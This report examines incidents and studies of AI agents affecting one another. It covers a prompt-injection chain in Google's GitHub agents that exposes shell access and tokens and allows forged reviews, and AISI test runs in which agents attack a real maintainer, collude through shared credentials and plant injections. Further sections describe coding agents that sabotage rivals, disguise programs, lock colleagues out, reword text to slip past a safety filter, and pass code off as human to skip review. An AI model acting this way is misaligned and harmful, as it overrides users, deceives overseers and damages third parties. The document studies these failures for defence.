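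| Gemini agent | Trusted accounts, with a comment starting "@gemini-cli" | The comment, as its prompt | Run any shell command, with a token for editing comments and reviewing pull requests |
| Analysis agent | Anyone, by opening or updating an issue or pull request | The issue or pull request | Post comments |
| Fixing agent | Trusted accounts, with the comment "/adk-issue-fix" | The issue and all its comments | Write code and open pull requests, with a long-lived token and a Google Cloud key within reach |

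Both public-facing agents posted comments through adk-bot, which was an ordinary user account despite its name. Google's team had made it a collaborator on the project, so its comments counted as coming from a trusted person, no matter who had caused an agent to write them.

Lisichkin's first attempts failed because the triage agent had instructions to apply the project's contribution guidelines and ignored text unrelated to them. So Lisichkin wrote a pull request that met the guidelines, with a summary and test results. In a note at the end, Lisichkin wrote that changes of this kind went through an automated reviewer, which responded only to comments starting with "@gemini-cli", and asked the triage agent to post one. The agent posted the comment, which started the Gemini agent with a prompt that Lisichkin had written.

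That prompt only asked the Gemini agent to list its tools. The answer included a shell tool, which surprised Lisichkin because the agent had seemed limited to a fixed set of GitHub functions. But its configuration had no list of permitted tools, so it could run any command, including one that revealed its token.

The token could not change code directly, but it could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews. Lisichkin worked out how an attacker might combine these permissions. The attacker opens a pull request that hides malicious code in a genuine fix, and waits until a collaborator asks for a review. The attacker then opens a second pull request containing the planted instructions. With the token, the attacker rewrites the collaborator's comment to look like a request for an automated review, posts an approving review in the bot's name, and cancels the request for a human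 reviewer. A maintainer who opens the first pull request then sees a complete review record, although no review took place.

Lisichkin tested the hand-over between agents on a replica of Google's set-up and reports no success rate. Another researcher had already got the live triage agent on Google's own repository to post a marker text, so that agent was open to planted instructions too. The weakness was in a production system, but Lisichkin describes no actual attack that used it. Pillar Security nevertheless calls this the first real case of one agent exploiting another in a production system.

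The second pair could have done more harm. Outsiders could write everything the fixing agent read about an issue. The agent's only safeguard was a filter that allowed only commands beginning with "git" or "gh", two standard repository tools. But Git can launch other programs, and the filter did not cover the agent's file-writing tool, so the agent could write a harmful script and have Git run it. Lisichkin sent Google a video of the full attack, from a poisoned issue to the theft of adk-bot's token. Outsiders can't see that token's permissions, so it is unclear whether a thief could have changed the toolkit's code. Google said the Cloud key gave access to Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, within a project it used only for managing GitHub.

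Google hardened the repository in response to the first report. It gave Lisichkin credit but no payment, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code. Google had removed the second pair's workflows by 2 July 2026, and on 21 July it confirmed that it had fixed the problem. In response to the second report, it noted that code passes through a further internal review before it reaches the company's codebase.

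### The confused deputy

Like the fake error messages that redirect a team of agents, this attack exploits a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

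The workflow on Google's repository confirmed that adk-bot was allowed to instruct the Gemini agent, but it did not check the stranger whose request adk-bot was passing on. Agents make this old problem harder to contain because they may act on any sentence they read, whereas a user could mislead the compiler only through the inputs its programmers had designed it to accept, such as a file name.

Security specialists usually advise giving each program only the permissions its job requires. The triage agent's tools, which let it view, label and comment on pull requests, already came close to that. The danger was that one of its comments could start a stronger agent. Working out what an agent can do therefore means adding up its own permissions and those of every agent it can start, directly or through other agents.

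Google could have removed the comment tool, but then the triage agent could not have told contributors what was missing from their pull requests. The stronger agent might still have read the attacker's instructions without adk-bot's involvement, if a real maintainer had asked it to fix a poisoned issue.

One remedy is to keep strangers' text and powerful credentials in separate agents. Without that separation, a single public issue was enough to take over the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, as Lisichkin described in *My Agentic Trust Issues* (2026). The first pair of agents on the Agent Development Kit repository had a form of separation, since the triage agent read what strangers wrote and only trusted people could call the Gemini agent. It failed because adk-bot was a collaborator and so could call the Gemini agent too.

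### What separation and human approval cost

The separation works only if the weaker agent can't start the stronger one. Lisichkin recommends giving agents their own accounts with narrow permissions, and making any hand-over to a stronger agent depend on something an attacker can't forge by planting text. If the triage agent had posted from an account without collaborator status, writing "@gemini-cli" would not have started the stronger agent.

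The drawback is that agents can no longer pass work to a stronger agent by themselves. This would have mattered little to Google, since only people were meant to call the Gemini agent. It would matter much more to a company whose agents routinely delegate to each other, because someone would have to authorise each hand-over or write fixed rules for which requests may go through.

Human approval also takes up maintainers' time, which the agents are meant to save. Its protection depends on when it happens and what the person looks at. Someone who approves the start of a job may miss an instruction buried in a long issue, so approval of the finished code is more likely to stop an attack. Google relied on this final approval when it judged the first report. But the forged review in Lisichkin's scenario was aimed at the person giving it, who might well skim a change that a colleague and a bot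 seemed to have checked. Final approval would protect better if no agent's token could edit other people's comments or submit an approving review.

### Test runs that found each other

In late July 2026, agents on GitHub began using one another's accounts without a human attacker directing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well models could break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the test 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI isolated the agents from its other systems by running them in virtual machines (simulated computers). But it deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against harmful hacking.

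In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were Mythos 5 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with any agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI reports that later agents found and used these.

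Pignati (2026), in *Not an Isolated Case*, gives more detail from AISI's technical report. One agent had created a GitHub account and published its access token while setting up a way to control other machines. Agents in separate runs found the token and used the account. Some assumed it belonged to a competitor in the challenge, while others recognised another instance of themselves. One agent then wrote ground rules in a shared repository. Agents were not to use up the account's request quota or overwrite the shared task file without waiting, and they were to post any solutions for "future" agents. Nobody had told them to do any of this. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* likewise describes a repository that served as a message board for instructions and credentials. Pignati's employer and NSFOCUS are both security companies, and both accounts retell AISI's findings, so neither independently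 confirms them.

Little of this was manipulation, because the offers and rules seem to have been honest. It was closer to collusion, which is cooperation between agents that benefits them or raises their task scores, against the intentions of the people they serve. An agent that took a solution from the shared file would have got credit for a problem it had not solved, and AISI would have overestimated its abilities.

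Mythos 5 tried to manipulate agents outside the test by hiding an instruction in a GitHub issue for coding assistants such as Claude Code or Codex to pick up. As far as AISI knows, this did not work. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later re-created the incident in simulation. In one of these simulations, the model reasoned that an injection in a comment "could work if the agent triages the whole thread". Lisichkin had used much the same method against Google's triage agent, but here an agent came up with it while pursuing its own task.

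Mythos 5 also misread the maintainer's CLAUDE.md, a repository file that holds instructions for a coding assistant. It often concluded from the file that the maintainer was an AI agent and part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a human who uses coding assistants would have the same file.

### How much one run influenced another

The shared token is the best evidence that one run affected another. It was secret and no agent could have guessed it, so an agent that used it must have got it from what another agent left behind. Similar behaviour proves little, because instances of the same model facing the same problem may look in the same places and come up with similar rules without any contact. The token also let an agent avoid GitHub's sign-up checks, which had blocked several attempts to create accounts.

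The virtual machines did not keep the runs apart, because the agents could all read and write on the same public website. AISI has since worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left there, and is building finer controls on internet access. AISI had allowed access because a real attacker would have it, so tighter controls may make the tests less realistic.

It is much less clear whether the messages changed what any agent decided to do. An agent that shared the account considerately after reading the ground rules might have done so anyway. The task also pushed agents to look for help elsewhere. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended way into the network, leaving no legitimate solution. AISI warns that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

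A method used by Järviniemi and colleagues could help settle the question. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from the worst run, edited it, and let the model continue from there with simulated tools. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said attacking would cause harm when asked directly. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

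These edits changed only what the model knew about the maintainer, so they didn't test the influence of other agents' messages. Deleting another agent's message from a summary in the same way would show whether the message had made a difference. An agent's own account of why it cooperated would be weaker evidence, because Mythos 5's answers about the attack poorly predicted whether it would continue.

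## Whether agents notice that a peer is lying

An agent can refuse a planted instruction, but to protect itself from a false report, it must work out that the report is wrong or that its source is unreliable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a direct test of whether Claude models can do this.

### Four scouts, one of them a liar

In each run, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scouts, which were scripts written by the researchers. Each scout reported on part of the world, such as the speed of one route, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

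The overlap is what makes a lie detectable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the listener knows traffic on the south road moves at 50 km/h and has to decide whether the north road is faster. Scout A reports 60 for the north road and scout C reports 20. One of them is wrong, but the listener can't tell which. Then scout B also reports 60. C now contradicts two scouts who agree with each other, so if there is only one liar, it must be C. A listener that averages all three reports gets

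$$\frac{60 + 60 + 20}{3} \approx 46.7$$

and takes the south road, which is slower. A listener that drops C's report takes the north road. It can also ignore C later on, when C is the only scout reporting on some other road.

Anthropic compared its models with two fixed policies. "Trust everyone" averages every report, even when reports contradict each other. "Learn who lies" excludes the liar's reports once they have contradicted two other scouts. The gap between the two policies is how much a listener can gain by noticing the lies. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models, Anthropic's mid-sized line, fell to about 62 percent. Newer models closed more of the gap, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

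A scout that rarely lies is harder to catch, though it also does less damage. If it lies in a fraction $p$ of decisions, and a fraction $q$ of those lies concern something that two other scouts also report, exposure takes an average of $1/(pq)$ decisions. If both are one half, that is four decisions. If $p$ is 0.1 and $q$ is still one half, it is twenty, which is longer than a whole run. A scout that lied only about things no other scout reports would be more worrying. The scripted scout lied at a fixed rate, so Mythos 5's result is evidence that it can handle an unsophisticated liar.

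### When the lone source is right

Social psychologists devised the hidden-profile test in the 1980s to study how groups of people pool what they know. The facts that all members have favour a wrong option, and the facts that point to the right one are scattered among the members. Nobody lies in the test, but the group has to listen to information that only one member has.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels across a bridge, that East Town has shelter beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one thing the others don't:

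- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave North Hill, which is still reachable by its driveway, but no agent can work that out alone.

Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options in decisions about hiring, investment, buying property and similar matters, with 400 runs per model. It measured how often a majority voted for the right option. For an upper bound, it had a single agent with all the facts decide alone.

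| Who decided | Study | Right after group discussion | Right when deciding alone with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | about 85% | near 100% |
| Other Claude models | Anthropic | 17–36% | near 100% |
| Average of 15 models | Li and colleagues | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 | Li and colleagues | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | Li and colleagues | 23.3% | 73.3% |
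| People, the same three tasks | Li and colleagues | 38.5% | 60.4% |

Except for those running Mythos 5, the Claude groups did worse than chance, because the shared facts led them towards the wrong answer. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, since Li and colleagues scored the agents' individual choices and used different tasks. But the failure appeared in both, across the GPT, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Claude families, so it is much better established than the result with the scouts, which comes from Claude models alone. People have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent far more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member knew.

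### Why more suspicion is not the answer

An agent that distrusted its peers more would do better with the scouts and worse in the hidden-profile test. With the scouts, the report that stands alone is the lie. In the hidden-profile test, it may be the fact that settles the matter. Suppose a report from a single source is true with probability $h$, and that acting on it gains $G$ if it is true and costs $L$ if it is false. Acting on it pays when

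$$hG > (1-h)L$$

With equal stakes, the agent should act on the report if it is more likely true than false. For an honest colleague, $h$ is close to 1, so the agent loses by ignoring the report. For a scout that lies three times out of four, $h$ is 0.25, so the agent should not act on the report. An agent that trusts both equally can improve on one test only by getting worse on the other. Anthropic makes this argument and notes that human trust depends on the source and the setting.

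But an agent can often tell the two situations apart. The lying scout contradicts other scouts about the same road, while the fact about the dam contradicts only the conclusion the group was leaning towards. So an agent could check facts against other facts and give less weight to how many peers favour a conclusion. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that the two skills are compatible. The hard case is a decisive fact that has a single source and that nobody can check. People have institutions for such cases. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. A reputation for lying also hurts the liar, but Anthropic points out that agents so far have no reputation to lose.

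Groups may fail the hidden-profile test mainly because agents don't share what they know, rather than because they distrust each other. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents accepted and used the facts once they were disclosed. Without that requirement, they tended to agree with each other before the hidden facts came up, and adding more agents made this worse.

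A milder remedy also worked, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80 percent. For two rounds, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. On a smaller set of tasks, telling one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 percent. Requiring every agent to share facts seems more promising, because an agent told to dissent may disagree without adding any.

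### Warnings and false alarms

*Agents of Chaos* describes a less controlled study. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, access to a Discord chat server and control of their own computers. Many of the researchers tried to trick the agents, and people initiated most of what the agents did. The incidents show what can happen, but they don't establish how often it happens.

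In one case, an agent warned another about a person. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later their owner reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug saw that Mira had received the same request and warned her that the researcher was trying the same trick on both of them. Mira agreed to stop complying and asked their owner for guidance. Nobody had told the agents to compare the requests they received. The shared summaries revealed the pattern, which neither agent could have seen from its own messages.

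Agents can also spread false warnings. A researcher changed their display name to pose as the owner of an agent called Ash, then told Ash that a certain man was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook. Ash had detected the same trick in an existing channel by comparing permanent user IDs, but it accepted the name in a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier attempt. Impersonation also occurred on the message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026. When a researcher asked another agent to broadcast a fake system update to other agents, it decoded the hidden instructions in the update and refused to pass them on.

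Doug and Mira also showed that agreement between agents can be weak evidence. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents rejected the email. They then asked the Discord account whether it was genuine, accepted its yes as proof, and treated each other's agreement as further confirmation. They were right to reject the email, but an impostor using the account would also have said yes.

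Overlapping reports expose a lie only if the sources are independent, but both agents relied on the same account and ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a code branch. Agents this similar may well make the same mistake when judging whether a peer is lying.

### Instructions on Moltbook

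Moltbook offers far more material than any laboratory, but it's hard to tell there whether one agent's post changed what another did. Counts of posts containing instructions vary with the definition. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, classed 18.4 percent of 39,026 posts as likely to prompt action. They counted any post with at least one word from a list that included "do", "use" and "should", so the figure includes a great deal of harmless advice. *When Agents Talk* classed only 1.48 percent of posts as malicious, using a language model to classify posts and a security expert to review those the model flagged.

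Manik and Wang found that posts containing instructions drew a larger share of cautionary replies, which they interpreted as an early form of social regulation. They identified the replies by keywords too, and had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction. *When Agents Talk* didn't measure compliance either. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that hostile posts got six times the engagement of normal ones, but an agent can comment on a post without obeying it.

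Posts may have had little influence. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, and found that 91.4 percent of authors never returned to their own threads and 64.6 percent of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they answered. Only 3.3 percent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms.

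The agents did follow instructions from Moltbook itself. Every 30 minutes, their software fetched a checklist from the platform's server for them to carry out. Around 1 March 2026, a new version told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 percent. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect. When upvoting became a step on the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose, but only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. Other parts of the checklist changed at the same time, and the data cover only the four days after the change, so the exact effects are uncertain. Still, the results fit the experiments on mind viruses, where text spread best from a file that the software always loaded. An attacker who took over Moltbook's checklist could probably steer far more agents than one who wrote posts.

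### Who was writing the posts

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop, which is true only in a narrow sense. People write the agents' configuration files, and they can tell an agent to post something or post through its account themselves.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at timing. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule, so its posts should come at regular intervals, while an owner may step in at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean:

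$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Li classed 15.3 percent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8 percent as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. Li also traced six phenomena that had made headlines, such as a religion and anti-human manifestos, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. As a check, Li used a 44-hour shutdown after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The irregular accounts came back first, as one would expect if people were paying attention to them.

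The 54.8 percent figure is probably too high. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Moltbook changed its recommended schedule from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for a week, then every 30 minutes for a week, would score about 1.24 and be counted as human-influenced even if no human was involved.

It is also unclear how many people were behind the agents. Li cites the security company Wiz, which counted every registered agent and found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. In the profiles they had collected, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked accounts on the social network X, almost all with exactly one agent. But 71.1 percent of the X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, so one person could easily have owned many of them.

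Humans were clearly behind some of the manipulative posts. According to *When Agents Talk*, two accounts, probably under one operator, published 7,179 posts on 31 January 2026, nearly 5,000 of them in one minute. Of these posts, 1,884 used fake system messages to try to get other agents to upvote and follow the accounts.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence and draws on interviews with 11 agent owners and a survey of 53. All 11 interviewees had set up their agents personally and given them guidance or material. One widened his agent's subject from food prices to finance because its replies had become repetitive. Of the 53 owners surveyed, 50 had changed something about their agent. Most of these owners had unusually distinctive agents and probably put in more effort than most.

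Lai and colleagues also found that agents' posts became narrower over the weeks and slightly more like other agents' posts. As with the test runs on GitHub, that similarity doesn't prove that the agents influenced one another.

### A stubborn minority

An agent can change what its peers do by never changing its own behaviour, without lying or giving instructions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Software repeatedly paired agents at random from a population, usually of 24. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list to serve as a name. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last few rounds and did not know that they belonged to a larger group. Populations still settled on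 a single name, in most cases within about 15 rounds.

The researchers then took populations that had all settled on one of two names and added agents that always used the other. Once there were enough committed agents, everyone else switched. The share needed depended on the model and the name. Each model had a stronger name, which its populations tended to settle on when they started without an agreed name. In a Llama 3 population, 2 percent committed agents were enough to overturn the weaker name, while overturning the stronger name in a Llama 2 population took 67 percent. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name with no committed agents at all. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent.

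The 2 percent figure amounts to one agent in a population of 48. At the start, any other agent had about a 6 percent chance of having met that agent in the three rounds it could remember. A single agent could hardly have imposed a new convention on a group that had no inclination to leave the old one. More likely, it pushed the group towards a name that the model already tended to choose.

The committed agents told no lies, so the agents that switched had no deception to spot. Switching was sensible because the game rewarded matching. If a norm concerned safety or honesty, agents would have their own reasons to resist switching, and Ashery and colleagues note that such norms remain to be tested. The number of committed agents needed to sway a group varied widely among the four models they used (Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024), so their figures are a poor guide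 to the number needed with current models.

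## Three coding agents with conflicting orders on one server

The agents in the naming game all gained by agreeing. Agents that work for different people may have conflicting orders and the power to undo each other's work. Anthropic tested this in the August 2026 report that also describes the lying scouts. The researchers created the conflict that led the agents to deceive each other, but nobody told them to do so, and no outside attacker took part.

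### One backend, three languages

Each episode used three instances of one Claude model, each running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. Each agent had to migrate this backend to a different language from the other two. TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* gives the languages as Go, Rust and TypeScript.

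At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. The researchers gave them no ready-made way to talk to each other, as *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critique of the experiment, points out. The agents did have root rights, which let a user change almost anything on a machine, including other users' accounts. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

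### From interference to sabotage

Suppose the Rust agent deploys a first version and a little later finds the server running Go. Another agent with different orders could have caused this, as could a faulty script or an intruder. All the models Anthropic tested quickly concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the other agents while protecting their own work.

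These protections escalated the conflict. If the Rust agent installs a program that restores its version whenever another one appears, the Go agent sees its work vanish a second time and has more reason to suspect that someone is working against it. The agents later disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that kept finding and stopping rival programs. Anthropic describes some of this as self-replicating malware, and its examples are all ordinary software, not self-replicating prompts.

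Some of the sabotage relied on deception. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust backend identify itself as "typescript" in its health check, a status message that other programs use to confirm that a service is running. The TypeScript agent used a watchdog program to guard its own backend, and the false message was meant to keep the watchdog from interfering with the Rust backend. An Opus 4.8 agent gave a hostile script an innocent-looking name so that a rival searching for it would overlook it.

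Agents also planted malicious code that looked like another agent's. Besides hiding the culprit, this may lead the Go agent, for example, to retaliate against the TypeScript agent for sabotage by the third agent. An outsider could exploit the same weakness. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told TechRadar that an attacker would only need to change the shared environment so that an agent thought the situation was hostile, without compromising any agent. The experiment did not test such an attack, but the agents were quick to suspect an enemy.

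### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. An episode ended by force if an agent locked its rivals out, for instance by disabling their accounts. It ended in passivity if all but one agent gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. The other episodes never settled.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.

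The 98 percent figure covers only how the Mythos 5 runs ended, so it doesn't show how often the model avoided doing damage first. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce, and Anthropic counts these runs as truces. Anthropic reports that Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively. On a real server, even a temporary lockout could stop a colleague from fixing an urgent fault.

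One Mythos Preview agent considered such a lockout in its reasoning, noting that it could remove the other two agents' administrator rights. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but still treated it as a possible public service because the alternative might be an endless deployment war that would make the system unusable.

### Apologies in the repository

Agents stopped fighting when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these episodes, they left commit messages (notes stored with each change to the code) or Markdown files (plain-text documents) in the shared code to apologise, explain the conflict and arrange a truce. They also removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly by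 hiding a background program.

An apology of this kind could be a trick, since the agents had been disguising programs on the same server shortly before. But the other agents could verify part of it by checking whether their accounts worked again and whether the hostile script had stopped. Restoring a rival's access also gives up an advantage, so it is better evidence of good faith than any wording. Anthropic did not test whether the agents responded more to the apologies or to the clean-up. A rerun in which one agent apologised but left its scripts running would help separate the two.

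### A tournament the users had not asked for

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a tournament in which they compared how well the application performed in each language, and the winner took over the codebase. In the example Anthropic quotes, the Rust agent proposed an objective test because it expected Rust to win. It described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping" (picking whichever measure favours your side). The Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

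This is a borderline case of manipulation. Nothing suggests that the Rust agent faked the results, but it chose the test for its likely result and tried to keep the others from noticing.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents' deal dropped two of the three users' requirements. It is right that the agents made the decision, but it makes the loss sound more avoidable than it was. If the server could run only one version, any settlement would have disappointed at least two users. The problem is that the agents made a choice that belonged to people, using a standard those people may not have cared about. A team might want Go because its programmers already know it, which no performance test would reveal. Agents that stood down and asked for help also left their orders unfinished, but they left the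 choice to the users.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, sees two aims that are hard to train together. Developers want agents to keep to their assigned goals when a group of agents wants something else, but not to pursue those goals so eagerly that they take extreme action or resist correction. The agents that disabled accounts were too eager, while the two that conceded the tournament may have been too ready to go along with the group. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to serve as subagents under an orchestrator. OpenAI suspects that such training made its own agents more deferential. Anthropic calls the tournaments emergent, but does not say whether it had trained Mythos 5 to cooperate with other agents.

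### How much carries over to ordinary use

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that conflicting orders and root access rarely occur together in normal use, so the experiment is closer to a stress test. It shows how a conflict can develop, but not how often conflicts will occur. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but doesn't identify the case.

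Agents can also fight without conflicting orders, as Anthropic saw when Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems. A fault in the set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of the agents killed the others' processes and used disguised names and decoys to avoid being killed themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reacting to words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary to get past it. One agent's correct answer would not have ruled out another's, so unexplained interference over shared resources seems to have been enough to start the fighting. Anthropic had seen this only once by June 2026, so it may well be rare.

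Single agents sometimes overstep in similar ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. In some of these cases, evidence from inside the model suggested it knew it was overstepping. In one example, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

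Even the older models can work side by side when they share a goal and are better separated. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that did worst in the migration experiment, but Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes how 16 Opus 4.6 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set them to work on one codebase. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in a separate container, a sealed-off environment, and sent finished changes to a shared repository. Anthropic explains that each agent also had to claim a task with a "lock" before starting, so that no two agents would tackle the same problem.

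Agents with a common goal did not always work well together either. In another experiment from its August report, Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a fantasy game together. In runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged very few, often because the agents abandoned changes that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because their agents stayed out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a good deal of shared code. Anthropic describes wasted work and isolation in these runs, but no sabotage.

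These comparisons suggest that the conflicting orders and the shared server mattered a great deal, but they can't show which mattered more, because the compiler agents had a common goal as well as separate copies and locks. A more informative test would keep the conflicting orders but remove the root rights, or tell the agents from the start that they had colleagues.

Milder conflicts seem likely in everyday use. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings where simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents overrode other users' requests, made unsupported claims about other people, or stalled as the team grew. Requiring agents to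 read their messages before placing a group order rescued more failed orders than trying again did. Some of the failures therefore happened because agents hadn't found out what other people wanted, which was also how the fight over the backend began.

The high truce rate may be as hard to generalise as the sabotage. All three agents in an episode ran on the same model, so an argument that seemed fair to one would probably seem fair to the others. Agents from different developers may find it harder to agree. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is also somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. It could have behaved better for that reason, although its behaviour did not change dramatically when researchers artificially reduced this suspicion in other tests.

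### What successful coordination takes

Anthropic suspects that agents need two things to resolve such conflicts on their own. One is the habit of considering what the other agents know and want in order to predict how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating, using their instructions as justification. An agent that had thought about its rivals' position might have guessed that they had orders too and would see a lockout as an attack.

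The other is the judgement to stop and ask a human when a situation is unclear. This is difficult because developers also want agents to overcome obstacles without help, and the same persistence can lead an agent to treat a colleague as an obstacle. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy new shoes. The request has unstated limits, such as size and budget. Similarly, an order to migrate a backend doesn't normally include permission to disable a co-worker's account.

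The experiment did not measure the two abilities separately, but agents probably need both. An agent that understood the others would have known why their orders conflicted, but not whose order should prevail. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, made a similar point to TechRadar, saying that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. As far as Anthropic's account shows, none of the three users outranked the others, so even a very perceptive agent could not have worked out the right language and could only have recognised that someone else had to decide.

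Anthropic also argues that greater ability does not by itself improve coordination, since more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. The results only partly support this. Newer models settled their conflicts far more often than older ones, and Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, but some of those truces followed lockouts, which are better evidence for Anthropic's view.

### Whether the users found out

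According to the full headline of VentureBeat's *Three Claude agents given conflicting orders sabotaged each other*, the agents also didn't tell users what they had done. Krell told TechRadar much the same. Anthropic's report doesn't support such a general claim. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents explained the conflict in writing and asked for human help. But the report doesn't include the number of agents that informed their users, or what users heard after a lockout.

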